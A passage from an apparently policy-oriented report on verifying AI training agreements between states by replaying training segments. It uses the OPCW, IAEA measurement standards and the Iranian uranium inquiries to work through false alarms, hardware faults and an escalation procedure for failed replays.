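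The IDC's analysts stop much earlier, after running a screening program that marks clearly natural events. The remaining events are simply those it could not rule out. The treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states. Once it is in force, an on-site inspection will need 30 of the 51 votes on the Executive Council. Under the treaty text that Nuke Watch reproduces, the Council must also consider complaints that a state has abused its rights, which might discourage baseless accusations.

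Leaving the judgement to governments works best when others can check it. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test after a small tremor near its test site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists in several countries located the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. Outsiders would have no such way to correct a government's judgement about a failed replay.

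The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on national laboratories for much of its measurement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that OPCW inspectors send away. The OPCW recodes the sample and adds a control and a blank, as Atas describes, much as the IAEA does with swipes. The secretariat then compiles the results for the inspection report. The Convention has no formula for combining results that disagree, so the secretariat would have to explain the difference before it could rely on either laboratory.

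Matching results from laboratories in two countries are hard to dismiss as one government's invention, but they show only that the sample contained a chemical, not who used it. Until 2018, the OPCW's own investigators could establish that an attack in Syria had involved chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. Member states voted that year to give them one. In April 2020, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017. A year later, member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. OPCW staff can now accuse a state in some cases, but governments decide the penalty.

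### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. A designated laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It must normally take a test every calendar year.

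A designated laboratory that fails a test gets no real samples while it is suspended, and it may lose its designation. In March 2026 four of the 29 were under suspension. The only laboratories with a C or a D among their last three grades were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so a state's size or wealth evidently does not protect its laboratory.

In each proficiency test, one laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the results. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that scientists at Livermore, which also analyses swipes for the IAEA, have 15 days to find the suspicious chemicals in six samples. They do not know which chemicals to look for, and the possibilities are practically endless. The tests also cover the chain of custody and how laboratories report their results, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

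In scoring its laboratory tests, the OPCW punishes a false accusation more severely than a missed violation. Under its 1997 rules, a laboratory that reports a chemical that is not in the sample fails the test outright. But a laboratory can miss one chemical in three consecutive tests and keep its designation, according to Atas. Parties to a replay agreement would have to weigh the same two mistakes when they decide how many failed replays amount to an accusation.

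### How far apart can two honest measurements be?

OPCW laboratories answer a yes-or-no question about each chemical. Nuclear accounting instead compares measured amounts, and two measurements of the same barrel almost never agree exactly, even when both are made honestly, so the IAEA has to know how much difference is normal. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainty that a typical plant laboratory should achieve under ordinary conditions for each method and type of material.

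The values are goals, not legal limits. The IAEA first estimates them from more than 30 years of operators' declarations paired with its own measurements. Specialists from plants, laboratories and safeguards authorities then agree on the final figures. States including Argentina, China, Russia and the United States supported the latest revision, so they would find it harder to complain later that the IAEA invented the standard.

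Each value contains two kinds of error. Random error differs from one measurement to the next and largely averages out over many samples. Systematic error, for example from a badly calibrated instrument, pushes every result in the same direction and does not average out.

The earlier example of the 50 barrels shows why this matters. The IAEA samples one barrel and measures 87.5 percent uranium instead of the declared 88.0, a relative difference of 0.57 percent. For oxide powder, the target value for the random error of sampling is 0.2 percent. For titration, the random and systematic errors are 0.1 percent each. If the operator's own measurement has the same errors, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

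$$\sqrt{2\,(0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2)} \approx 0.35\ \text{percent}.$$

The observed difference is only 1.6 times this uncertainty. Honest measurements would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, so a single barrel proves very little. Now suppose the IAEA samples ten barrels and finds the same average difference. The random part shrinks, and the uncertainty falls to

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.2^2 + 0.1^2}{10} + 0.1^2\right)} \approx 0.17\ \text{percent}.$$

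The difference is now 3.3 times the uncertainty, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. The IAEA would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Inspectors would still not know whether the operator had stolen uranium or used a faulty instrument. They could find out by having the operator measure a reference material. If the instrument reads half a percent too high, that error probably explains the discrepancy. If it reads correctly, inspectors have to look more closely at the barrels. An operator could also make a theft harder to detect by taking less. Removing 25 kilograms instead of 75 from the 50 barrels would produce a difference of about 0.19 percent, barely more than the uncertainty for ten barrels.

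### The particles at Natanz, 2003

In the first half of 2003, inspectors took samples at a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. The laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch uranium gas. This finding did not match Iran's declarations. The IAEA presented the results to Iran on 11 June (IAEA, 2003).

The most alarming explanation for the particles was that Iran had secretly produced highly enriched uranium. An IAEA spokesman said there were several others, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iran Open to Inspections After IAEA Reportedly Finds Enriched Uranium* (2003). In August Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, which conflicted with its earlier claim that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help.

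Inspectors also wanted samples from a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. In June, the IAEA (2003) reported that Iran had refused. Iran allowed the sampling in August, after considerably altering the premises. The inspectors still found particles of both highly and low enriched uranium, and the IAEA discussed this finding with Iranian representatives on 16 September.

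By then, a resolution of 12 September by the Board of the IAEA (2003) had given Iran until the end of October to declare all its imported enrichment equipment and allow sampling wherever the agency considered it necessary. In October Iran admitted to undeclared tests of centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. These tests could account for some of the low enriched uranium, but not for the highly enriched particles.

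To test Iran's explanation for the uranium particles, the IAEA needed parts from the same supplier. Iran's parts had come through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the agency centrifuge components. The IAEA took swipe samples from them and compared the particles with those found in Iran. In September 2005, nearly 27 months after it first presented its results to Iran, it reported that the evidence tended on balance to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. It could not yet explain all of the contamination, especially the low enriched particles.

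Later that month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had concealed nuclear material and activities for years. The laboratories had measured the particles correctly, but it would probably have been wrong to conclude from them that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. The particles did, however, lead to an inquiry that exposed violations.

### The particles at Fordow, 2023

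On 21 January 2023, inspectors at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow discovered that Iran had changed the connection between two cascades (groups of linked centrifuges), making it "substantially different" from the one it had declared. Rudaw's *UN report* says the inspectors took samples the next day. The laboratories found particles containing up to 83.7 percent uranium-235. Iran had declared enrichment of up to 60 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent.

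Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was changing the process. This was possible, because enrichment can briefly overshoot when operators start or adjust a cascade. A particle shows how highly enriched the uranium is, but not how much operators produced at that level or for how long. Rafael Grossi said his inspectors would be able to establish whether the enrichment was a "one-time occurrence" or "a more dedicated effort", according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2023).

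Iran then supplied more information and operating data from the plant, which the IAEA compared with its own findings. The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says* (2023) quotes the agency's conclusion of 31 May that the information was "not inconsistent with Iran's explanation" and that it had no further questions "at this stage". The inquiry had taken a little over four months.

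This wording means that the evidence was consistent with Iran's explanation but did not prove it. Laurence Norman, a Wall Street Journal reporter quoted by Iran International, said the agency had little choice but to accept some plausible answers, though it could reopen a case if new information emerged. Britain, France and Germany noted the IAEA's assessment but still called such enrichment "wholly unacceptable" in a statement published by the UK government. The explanation also did not excuse the altered cascades, because Iran should have told the IAEA about the change in advance.

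The Fordow inquiry was much faster than the one at Natanz, probably because the inspectors already knew the plant and could compare the samples with its operating data. For Natanz in 2003, the most important evidence was in another country. For replay, this is a reason to collect logs, spare machines and reference results before anything goes wrong. However, a prover's logs are weaker evidence than an outside comparison because the prover may have written them.

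### Why an honest replay can fail

A mismatch between a replay and the committed checkpoint can come from a faulty chip, wrong settings in the record or a false declaration. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the "attribution problem". If a cheating state can plausibly blame a malfunction, it has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

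Baker and colleagues consider hardware errors very rare. They cite one study that found up to one memory error per billion hours of device operation and another that found up to thirty. A segment of 1,000 chip-days contains 24,000 chip-hours, so at the higher rate, the chance of an error in the segment is about 0.07 percent.

Experience with large training runs suggests the true figure could be higher. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted six cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. At that rate, a segment of 1,000 chip-days would have an almost 0.7 percent chance of containing one. Meta could restart from an earlier checkpoint after the six cases it noticed, but nobody knows how many it missed.

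Suppose an honest segment fails a replay 0.1 percent of the time. The chance of a false alarm then follows the same formula as the chance of picking a false segment. With 300 replays, an honest run would come under suspicion with probability $1-0.999^{300}$, or 26 percent.

The remedy that takes the least work is to replay every failed segment on another cluster, and the site rarely has to repeat more than one or two. If errors on the two clusters are independent, an honestly declared segment has a one-in-a-million chance of failing both times. Over 300 segments, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.03 percent.

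The parties could also ignore the first two failures and raise the alarm at the third, but a cheat would benefit from that too:

| When the site raises the alarm | Honest runs flagged | Runs with 1 percent false segments caught |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 300 replays | 26 percent | 95 percent |
| Three failures in 300 replays | 0.4 percent | 58 percent |
| Three failures in 630 replays | 2.6 percent | 95 percent |
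| One failure in 300, confirmed by an independent second replay | 0.03 percent | 95 percent |

The last row looks far better than the others, but it assumes that the two clusters fail independently. If both use the same faulty software or flawed chip design, they can produce the same wrong answer. If only one failure in ten has such a shared cause, the site flags about 3 percent of honest runs, a hundred times the figure in the table. The second cluster should therefore use different hardware and separately written software wherever the training method allows. This is difficult because the parties chose matched hardware so that the machines would behave alike.

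A second replay also cannot clear an honest prover if the chip fault occurred in the original run, because State A would then have committed to a checkpoint that contains an error. Correct replays would all match one another but not the checkpoint, just as they would if A had lied. A could reduce this risk by checking samples of its own work during training and restarting from an earlier checkpoint when it finds a fault. It could also commit to a hash of the weights after every step, which would show the step at which the replay first departed from the record, but not why.

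Wrong settings are easier to deal with. If A says that it recorded the wrong driver version, the site can try again with the right one. An exact match would be convincing, because a false record would practically never match by luck. The agreement should still list which entries A may correct. If A could also change the data or the code, it could add what it had left out.

### From a failed replay to a political decision

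Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that ends by attributing a mismatch to either error or malice, but leaves its details open. Baker and colleagues describe a range of responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a penalty. Together with the arithmetic above, their work suggests a procedure with four steps:

1. **Repeat the replay.** The site first runs a test workload. If this fails too, the mismatch does not count against A. Otherwise it runs the segment again. On 5,000 chips, this takes about five hours. If the second attempt matches, the site records a temporary fault and clears the segment.
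2. **Replay it elsewhere.** A different cluster repeats the segment with software from another source. A may correct the permitted settings at this point. If this replay matches, the fault probably lies in the first cluster, and engineers from both states examine it.
3. **Disclose more.** B replays more segments from the same part of the run, and the site reveals how large the difference is and where it begins. If that is not enough, people examine the files. Baker and colleagues would start with A's own most relevant employees and let B read A's code only as a later resort, because A would lose its confidentiality.
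4. **Take a political decision.** The technical staff report what they measured, which explanations they have ruled out and which remain. The governments then decide whether A has broken the agreement and what to do about it.

Each step sacrifices more secrecy or trust than the one before, so most honest failures should be resolved at the first or second. The prospect of these losses also gives A a reason to keep careful records. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA works in a similar way. After an ambiguous result, it may have to re-establish a plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive.

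A standing commission of experts from both sides could try to settle the matter quietly before the governments reach a formal decision. Baker and colleagues recommend this based on earlier arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a commission in 1972, and it resolved several smaller disputes. It was less successful with a large radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk. The United States challenged the radar in 1983, but the Soviet Union admitted only in 1989 that the radar violated their treaty on missile defences.

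A delay of that length would make a replay agreement useless, because a model can become obsolete within a year. Even the Fordow inquiry, at four months, took longer than the 100-day training run in the example. The parties should therefore set a deadline for each step, perhaps a few days for the replays and a few weeks for the disclosures. They would also have to decide in advance whether missing a deadline counts as a violation, because otherwise A could avoid an unfavourable finding by answering slowly.

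In an emergency, B could demand that A switch off some or all of its clusters during the inquiry. Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases because of the economic cost. The accelerators in the example data centre cost $5 billion. If they last four years, they lose about $3.4 million in value a day, so a 30-day pause would waste more than $100 million, not counting the delay to the model. If 26 percent of honest runs triggered a pause, no government would accept the agreement for long.

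Some cases will probably remain unexplained after the third step, as some of the particles in Iran did. One mismatch is weak evidence, but the parties can count such mismatches over the years. If faults in original runs caused 0.1 percent of honest segments to fail every replay, ten runs with 300 checks each would leave about three unexplained failures. An honest state would have ten or more only about once in a thousand such series. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability, against a state that might be hiding a large violation behind many ambiguous ones. Governments would still have to agree that the pattern was suspicious, and the accused state would have a vote on that unless the agreement removed it.
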